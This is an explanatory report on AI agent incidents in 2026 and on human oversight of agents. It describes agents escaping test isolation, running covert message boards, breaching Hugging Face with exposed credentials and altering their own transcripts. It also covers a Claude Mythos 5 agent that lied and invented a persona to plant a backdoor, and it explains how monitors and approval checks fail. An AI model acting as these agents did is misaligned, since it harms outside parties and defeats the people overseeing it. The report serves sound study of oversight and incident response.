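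The agents still had to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that stored software packages. Many agents shared this server, and the server itself could reach the internet. The agents misused it to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to get online.

Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard problems and collaborate with other agents.

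### The signs in May and June

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed. It left a note on the package server asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The notes were on OpenAI's own equipment, but OpenAI has not identified anyone who read them during the first two weeks.

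Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told. The team may not have known that agents also used six Hugging Face users' credentials that day, which they had found exposed on the internet, to set up a repository and a small application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI attributes this to unrelated research work and has no evidence connecting it to the July breach. Even so, anyone who had followed up the team's observation might have learned, 46 days before the break-in, that agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts.

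The next warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The responders apparently did not discover that agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

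This failure differed from those at FirstEnergy and Knight Capital. The alert arrived, people read it, and their investigation found the right cause. They understood what the agents were doing but did not think it mattered enough to interrupt the work.

OpenAI has not published their reasons. A hacking test naturally sets off hacking alarms, so staff may have seen many such alerts and expected this one to be harmless too. But in ExploitGym, each agent was supposed to break into a particular target on its own. Even if the alarm looked familiar, the agents were passing messages to one another and moving around the company's network, which the test was designed to rule out.

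OpenAI's public account of this period changed during August. Early that month, two of its researchers discussed the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*, they said the board had grown for about two months without staff noticing, until an outage on 4 July. In its technical report, published later that month, OpenAI acknowledged that staff had seen the board in May and again in June. The investigation was still under way at the time of the talk, and the news summary may have left out some detail, but anyone who relied on the earlier account would have concluded that the problem was a failure to detect the board.

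### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server made it fail. Monitoring systems raised an alert the next day, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50. They found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that an intruder had administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and withdrew the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's developer, JFrog.

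The repair of the damaged server was quick and thorough, but it also wiped the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response did not realise that the board existed or understand why communication between the agents was important. OpenAI still had the old messages in the preserved storage, but anyone who looked at the new server would not have seen them.

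FirstEnergy's IT staff made a similar mistake in 2003, when they restarted a server without asking the operators whether the alarms were working again. In both cases, capable people repaired equipment without finding out what their colleagues knew about the wider problem.

The repair also did not change the agents themselves. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. The company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Deleting the messages did not reduce this tendency. Someone who knew this history could have predicted that the agents would look for another way to communicate (projection, in Endsley's terms).

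OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The earliest transcripts that outside investigators examined begin at about 21:00 that day. Agents were back on the public internet about three hours later, by 00:06 on 8 July, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

### How the two companies found out

On 10 July, an agent found 14 more exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board. At 04:38 the next morning, agents got one of Hugging Face's servers to return confidential information, the first confirmed breach of its systems. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several parts of the company's infrastructure. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

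Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The attack had already slowed because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about 01:30 the previous day. The outside investigators suspected that some external process had ended these runs but could not establish what it was. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so probably no one there stopped the agents because of it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody involved seems to have suspected that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers.

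OpenAI found out because the agents had also attacked its own network. At 12:03 on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with the package server. At 14:43, while responders were still investigating, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. To prevent this, responders would have had to stop the ExploitGym runs within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert. They began stopping them at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

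On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials as part of its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies now had good evidence that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public the next day.

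OpenAI's monitoring was set up to protect its own systems, and none of the alerts the company has described concerned the harm its agents were doing to others. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have kept thinking it was a possible victim until Hugging Face traced the server's name.

### Counting back from the breach

The time budget for preventing the breach ended on 11 July. Counted in calendar days, this is how much of it remained at each sign:

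| Date | Sign | Who received it | What happened next | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message between agents | Nobody OpenAI has identified | Agents built a message board | 60 |
| About 26 May | The board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders responding in July did not know about the board | 46 |
| 27 June | Scanning of the network | Security responders | On-call staff advised against stopping the test | 14 |
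| 5 July | Administrator control of the server | Incident responders | They rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

OpenAI recognised its part in the breach nine days after it happened and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. That was 69 days after the first message and 23 days after the June alert.

The agents' speed does not explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the breach, because the company had weeks to do so, while the staff at FirstEnergy and Knight had less than two hours to respond. Once the attack began, OpenAI had only hours to stop it, and nobody at the company knew it was happening.

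Stopping the test on 27 June would not necessarily have allowed the on-call staff to prevent the breach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI launched in July, and they got online through a different flaw in a rebuilt server. The knowledge gained in June could affect those tests only if it reached whoever approved the restart on 7 July.

The decision-makers could then have asked for stricter isolation, or removed the tasks that drove agents to look for shortcuts. OpenAI later found 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even after hearing all this, the decision-makers might have trusted the repair and restarted the tests.

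### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

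That averages one message or file every six seconds over five days. If a person could read each in ten seconds (an assumed and optimistic figure), reading them all would take about 24 eight-hour days. A person could have seen that something was wrong without reading them all, because within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on a server meant for installing software.

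Even an overseer who read the board might have struggled to predict the attack. Many agents had already worked out the answers that ExploitGym required, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to find information about the scoring on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

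#### Nobody raised the alarm

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its job, and another wrote, "We can notify? No user."

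Some agents did escalate concerns, but they did so on the message board, where only other agents would respond. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A second agent refused consent on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed.

This incident is a reason for companies that run many agents not to assume that at least one would report the others. OpenAI could give agents a clear way to contact staff, but it is uncertain how many would use it, since the researchers saw no agent look for one.

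The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but seldom about hiding from people. This makes it harder to argue that the agents deceived the staff who saw the earlier signs. However, the researchers warned that their search could have missed rare or subtle examples.

#### Rebuilding the story afterwards

It was also difficult to work out afterwards what the agents had done. The board held about 1.2 million entries, because agents had split files into thousands of pieces. Most transcripts were extremely long and lacked small parts of the agent's activity. They did not record when individual actions happened, so the researchers had to estimate the times. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had altered part of the record. The researchers found only small test alterations that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

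The three researchers could not read so much material in the time available, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They checked what they could by hand. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They considered their account less certain than one of a simpler incident that people could examine themselves.

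They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. Their remit excluded the company's own investigation and its plans for improvement. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June, which is the public's main source on that question.

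Another objection to the arrangement is that the researchers depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI paid them no fee, but it supplied the data and the credits and could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers said that, apart from the gaps they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some judgements during drafting and editing, but they stood by their findings.

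They also left open whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. Within weeks, two people without access to OpenAI's records found evidence that it was.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers that visitors can edit. In May and June 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to it and turned parts of it into a message board, where they discussed how to complete technical tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Reuters first reported this in September, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relayed its findings.

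The site's only moderator noticed the first odd posts on 2 June, 25 days before the alert at OpenAI, and took them for spam. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes how the moderator spent many evenings deleting pages one at a time. The agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and created backups with names beginning "ZZZ". At one point, the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The edits stopped on 22 June, but cleanup took another five weeks.

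The moderator saw the sign early and acted on it every day, but could not stop the agents at their source. The people who could have stopped them worked for a company on another continent, and nothing suggests that the moderator knew whom to contact. A team at OpenAI had seen a similar message board about a week before the moderator first saw one, so people inside and outside the company had related evidence without knowing it.

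Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the wiki in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised behaviour by agents. They worked from what the agents had written on the site, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. About half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site after the edits.

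Together these clues make a strong case, though none would be enough alone, since anybody can choose a username and many companies rent computers from Microsoft. OpenAI also cited its own analysis when it disputed one expert's description of the activity as a hacking attempt, which suggests that it had examined the episode.

The dispute since then has been about what OpenAI knew and chose to disclose. Reuters reported that company officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept quiet, and that employees who wanted to investigate had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. It said it could not respond properly to findings it had not been allowed to read. It also said the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on the breach.

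That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's technical report does describe events that the company considers unrelated to the breach, including the use of Hugging Face accounts in May and the July attack on its own network. Agents using an outside website as a message board in the same period would have been at least as relevant. But "weeks earlier" does not establish that officials knew before the report came out on 26 August, and the accounts of internal resistance still conflict.

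### Why the warnings went no further

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This caution is fair, because it is easy to pick out three warnings once the outcome is known. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff dealt with that summer. If the on-call staff had looked into many harmless alerts in June, their decision on the 27th would be easier to understand.

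Without hindsight, staff can be excused for not foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, but they did not need to predict it to recognise two earlier failures of isolation. OpenAI was relying on isolation in place of its usual safeguards. In May, a team saw agents on the internet, which they were not allowed to access. In June, responders found agents communicating across tests that were supposed to be separate.

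A better explanation is that staff were not used to handling this kind of behaviour, which OpenAI says fell between the usual kinds of safety and security incident. A security team treats an intruder with administrator control as an emergency, closes the hole and removes the intruder's access, as OpenAI's team did in July. A researcher who studies how models behave might have been more concerned with why the agents had looked for the hole and whether they would do so again. OpenAI had no procedure for referring those questions to such a researcher. It has since begun to set rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

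The lack of a category would also have affected how people described what they saw. OpenAI has not released the June responders' messages, so the two examples here are invented. If the responders had written "Network scan traced to hacking test, no action needed", a manager would have had no reason to read further. "Agents in separate tests are sending each other messages and moving through our network" describes the same findings and would have been much harder to ignore.

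Divided responsibility made this worse. The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July each dealt with part of the problem, much as the operators at FirstEnergy's separate desks each heard different telephone calls. FirstEnergy's staff had minutes to share what they knew, whereas OpenAI's had weeks, so a shared record of unexplained agent behaviour might have been enough to connect the incidents. When responders investigated the server's failure on 5 July, they could have searched that record for the server's name and found the reports from May and June. OpenAI's admission that its leaders did not know about the board is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because it reflects badly on the company.

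Some employees point to pressure to release models on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*) that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on schedule, according to the text carried by DT Next under the same title. The employees said that no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged that it needed to move faster on security.

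The newspaper saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly gave a warning. It is less clear how much release pressure affected the decisions in June and July. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, though GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests. Restarting the tests two days after opening a security incident looks hasty, but the responders believed they had fixed the flaw. Deadlines may have had more influence earlier, when the company was deciding how much monitoring its tests needed.

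Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, told the newspaper that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have "very bad security, and also sloppy model training practices". He added that its competitors were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that models they were testing escaped and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. Poor practice at OpenAI may explain why it has had the most known incidents, but it cannot fully explain why such incidents go unnoticed if other companies missed theirs too.

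More evidence may come from the authorities. Besides Alabama's subpoena, other state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents, Sabin reported. The most useful documents would be anything the on-call staff wrote on 27 June. If the staff treated the message board as an ordinary part of a hacking test, OpenAI needs to teach its responders what isolation is supposed to prevent. Training them would not address the problem if they passed on a clear warning that somebody else set aside.

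## How people oversee AI agents in daily work

OpenAI's staff treated their misbehaving agents as an emergency. In ordinary work, the person who starts an agent usually oversees it, and has to catch its mistakes while also wanting it to finish the job. Software developers were among the first to do this every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on hour-long interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers let the developers define oversight themselves, asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into themes.

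### Configuring and planning

Much of the oversight that developers described happened before the agent acted. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another kept updating a file of instructions that explained the project to the agent. Others kept the default settings. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, without choosing the model behind it. Someone in that position could easily misjudge what an agent can do, as somebody at Amazon apparently did.

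Developers then asked the agent for a draft plan, questioned it and revised it, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. They also split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. One had learned to do this from experience, because an agent left alone would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project.

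### Why they seldom watched

Once the agent was running, developers rarely monitored it. Most never chose to read its written reasoning, and those who looked at the logs skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small, so developers could wait for a quick result and judge that instead.

Usage data from the AI company Anthropic fits their explanation. The median turn (a stretch of work before the agent stops) in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, had nearly doubled in three months to more than 45 minutes.

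Developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of watching the agent work. One noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting it midway was unreliable, so another developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

This works for a small task whose result the developer can throw away, but it is a poor way to supervise the longer jobs that people now give to agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a customer whose research agents work overnight and hand over finished code in the morning, when it may be too late to undo anything else they did.

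### Shortcuts in review

Developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and how carefully they reviewed it depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because they had not written the code. One developer spent a lot of time working out how to make a change as small as adjusting a font size. Whenever the agent fixed a fault, it might alter something else, so the developer had to review the code again.

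The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. In unfamiliar territory they tended to trust the agent, which is a form of automation bias. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed. Using a second agent this way helps only if the two make different mistakes, as with the paired searchers in Wolfe's experiments.

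Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts were necessary because nobody could review the systems completely. This is reasonable, but the interviews cannot show how many faults developers missed by taking shortcuts, because nobody compared the developers' accounts with the code they had approved. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers with less experience or smaller budgets might supervise agents differently.

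### The right answer by the wrong method

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh give an example of what a check on results can miss. For the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents carry out routine scientific tasks. They describe a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which the agent can go wrong when it turns the user's goal into a plan or when it carries out that plan.

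In one task, the laboratory gave an agent data from videos of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved when the light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed, then average those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers inside the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

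A review of the agent's steps showed that it had used one fly to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer with a slower or faster fly. The agent still passed a test of its output, and checking its plan would have helped only if the plan had mentioned the substitution.

The same laboratory had a good shortcut for checking another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something has already gone wrong. The plot is quick to check because the researcher knows how a fly walks.

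Even so, it cannot reveal every mistake. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

### What an approval demands of a person

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approving an agent's actions takes more memory and context than current interfaces support. To judge a request properly, a person has to remember what the agent has already done and foresee what might go wrong. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called "old_data". Deleting it is harmless if the agent copied the files elsewhere twenty steps ago, but disastrous if the copy failed. The user can't tell whether the copy succeeded from a prompt that shows only the command.

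Finding the missing context can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The field studies support part of the argument. Developers found agents' work hard to follow, and they kept tasks small partly to make review easier. But neither study measured memory, and the developers rarely watched agents live, so they reported no specific difficulties with doing so. Samir Passi also co-wrote the position paper and both field studies, so their agreement is not fully independent.

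In an experiment on how people approve AI agents' actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

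The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. It is weaker evidence for the argument about memory, because a tester could have recognised the command as dangerous without remembering anything about the job. More context on the screen might not have helped people who were barely reading the command.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands.

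### How often people approve, interrupt and opt out

Anthropic has also published figures on how people use Claude Code in practice. The figures below come from the February study, the August article on auto mode and an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|
| Users approved a permission prompt | 93% in the earlier article, 97% in August 2026 |
| Users rejected a plan | 39% |
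| New users let every action in a session run without asking | About 20% of sessions |
| Users with 750 or more sessions did so | Over 40% of sessions |
| Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent | 5% |
| Experienced users interrupted the agent | About 9% |
| Interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed | 25% |

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless. The planted command is better evidence because we know the right answer.

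Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some of these commands run automatically. Many of the rules were as loose as the "npm" rule that Kiro's users could set. For example, a rule that allows any Python command in practice allows the agent to do nearly anything.

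Growing trust is one explanation for the rise in automatic approval. But manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves as they learned the product, according to the study text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

The rate of interruptions nearly doubled, though from a low base, and The Decoder concluded that experienced users did not intervene much more often. The rate may have risen because users who turn approvals off can no longer refuse a single step and have to interrupt the agent instead.

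### Fewer approvals, or better-placed ones?

People who stop approving every command may be using their attention better. They reject plans 13 times as often as individual commands, which suggests that they think about the plans. Developers in the interviews also put their effort into planning and review. But a developer may reject a plan because they dislike its design, so the 39% rejection rate for plans does not show how many dangerous plans people catch. And as with the fruit flies, people who supervise the goal and the result well can still miss what happens in between.

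In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, an automatic checker blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the checker did not necessarily cause the difference.

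The checker also makes mistakes. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of those missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An organisation loses little by dropping approvals that nobody reads, provided that it has another safeguard against serious harm, such as narrow permissions, an isolated computer or a reviewer with enough time. The quarter of sessions that began with approval prompts bypassed probably had less oversight, except where users had set up such a safeguard.

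### The arithmetic of review

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes oversight as a problem of dividing up scarce attention. One person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds. For example, if a company runs 50 agents and each makes 20 tool calls an hour (uses of other software, such as running a command or opening a file), the total is 1,000 calls an hour. If a tenth of these need a person's approval, a single reviewer receives 100 requests an hour and has 36 seconds for each.

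That is long enough to read a short command, but hardly long enough to find out why the agent wants to run it. If a proper review takes two minutes, the company can work out how many people it needs:

**reviewers = agents × calls per hour × share sent to a person × minutes per review ÷ 60**

The work would fully occupy 3.3 reviewers (50 × 20 × 0.1 × 2 ÷ 60). Four reviewers would each be busy for 50 minutes of every hour, and five would each be busy for 40. Any alerts from monitoring software would add to the load.

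If the company keeps a single reviewer, that person will reach the 50th request after half an hour. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had seen 50 prompts caught about one in 20 dangerous commands.

### Ways to lighten the load

The company could change what it sends to reviewers or how it presents the requests. The figures in this table are also invented, and the results depend heavily on how long each review takes.

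| Arrangement | Reviews an hour | Minutes each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request separately | 100 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Related requests in groups of five | 20 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Only irreversible actions | 10 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Each request with a good summary | 100 | 1 | 1.7 |
| One checkpoint per agent every two hours | 25 | 6 | 2.5 |

**Reviewing only irreversible actions** saves the most time here and leaves five minutes for each important decision. Foster recommends that software tell agents which actions can be undone and that the others need a stronger justification. Auto mode already works partly this way. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because developers can review the edits later.

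It can be difficult to decide what counts as irreversible. Anyone at Meta could presumably have deleted the agent's forum post in seconds, but an employee had already followed its advice. A company should therefore ask whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself. Foster also suggests enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, so that they hold whatever the agent does.

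**Grouping requests** means letting the agent finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together. Mitchell and colleagues favour this because the reviewer can judge related actions side by side, which gives them some of the context that single prompts lack. However, the agent has already done the work by then, so grouping suits changes that are easy to reverse. A reviewer may also overlook a bad change among several good ones.

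A summary could give the agent's goal, recent actions and upcoming decisions. It is less useful if the agent writes it, because agents' explanations of their own work are often incomplete or wrong. Passi and Singh would instead let users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the fruit fly task, clicking on the average speed could have shown the user that all the data came from one fly.

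**Checkpoints** make the agent pause for approval at set points. Passi and Singh warn that people still struggle to judge half-finished work when they cannot tell how the agent produced it. A checkpoint works better if the reviewer knows what to look for, as with the plot of the fly's legs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. A biologist who had written "average each fly first" would have known which step to check.

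Mitchell and colleagues drew their remedies from research on several kinds of automation and did not test them on people who supervise agents. A company that adopts one of these remedies can test its reviewers with planted errors and time their reviews. If reviewers approve as often as before but take less and less time, they may have stopped reading. However, managers could misuse the timing records to judge staff, and reviewers who know they are being timed may wait before clicking.

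### A malicious contribution that people refused

In July 2026, two people stopped an agent that was trying to deceive them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would get it into the system it was meant to attack.

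AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but a student seems to have noticed it first. *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, who was looking for projects to improve his job prospects. Demir warned on the project's page that the proposed change contained hidden malware. The agent denied this, then posed as an engineer in Germany on a second account to support its denial.

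Demir wondered whether he was accusing someone unfairly. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change.

Demir had time to check because the code could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it. The delay did almost no harm, whereas at Knight Capital every minute of investigation cost millions of dollars. The need for the maintainer's approval protected the project only if the agent could not bypass it. SC Media reports that the agent also sent emails with malicious downloads to try to steal the credentials it needed to accept its own change.

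He had also chosen to examine one specific change and had no other requests waiting. He could test the code without relying on what the agent had told him, which mattered because its arguments were good enough to make him doubt himself. Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from its automatic checker for a similar reason, so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision.

Finally, Demir described the danger plainly to the project's maintainer, who could refuse the change. The moderator of the German wiki had also noticed an agent's odd behaviour, but could only delete pages while the agents made more.

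Luck also played a part, because Demir came across the code by chance. It is unclear whether the maintainer, whom Reuters could not reach, would have caught it alone. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI itself did not notice the agents' unsanctioned behaviour until 28 July, three days after it began, when a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. In all, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. The use of Tor triggered the alert, so an agent that attacked the project without it might have gone on for longer. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test, and is now adding some that can flag or block their actions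 as they happen.

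## OpenAI's 30-minute alert rule and the limits of automated monitoring

Unlike AISI, OpenAI already had software to monitor its agents before July 2026, and used it on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents. But OpenAI acknowledges that the software was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. In August, the company said it would extend this monitoring and set time limits for the people who respond to alerts.

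### What OpenAI announced in August

The monitors are AI models that read another model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down as it works, along with the actions it takes. They look for deception, cheating, attempts to get around safeguards and similar behaviour. Under the process that OpenAI published on 26 August, a worrying result leads to these steps:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes.
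2. If the alert is among the most severe, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour.
3. The staff may end the experiment straight away.
4. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step resembles a default stop, a rule that activity pauses unless somebody establishes in time that it is safe. In June, the on-call staff did not think they had the reason they needed to stop the test, but under the new rule they would have to justify letting it continue.

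People still have to carry out the pause, though, so the agents keep running if nobody responds to the alert. In August, OpenAI was working on software to end a test automatically in that case.

The two 30-minute limits run one after the other, so a response that meets both can take an hour after the monitors find something. That is longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost its $460 million. OpenAI's rule can prevent harm that takes hours to develop, but not harm that an agent can do with a single command.

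OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt every test of a given type at once. It had also not finished its rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

### What had changed by November

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gave an update on 29 October about the company's monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The monitoring had grown, but the paging covered less than the August announcement had suggested.

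| Measure | August | Late October |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review | Required for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Covers all training by trial and error, tests and tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work with somewhat weaker models |
| Time to notify staff | Goal of 30 minutes | Usually within 15 minutes for top-priority alerts, where paging is on |
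| Paging at any hour | Announced for the most severe alerts | Only for training the most advanced models |
| Pause after 30 minutes | Expected of staff, with an automatic version planned for unanswered pages | Automatic version still in development |

Some critical alerts can already pause the work automatically while staff investigate, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

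OpenAI's monitors check everything its employees do with Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI has switched off pages from that traffic. A monitor could therefore record a serious problem there without paging anyone.

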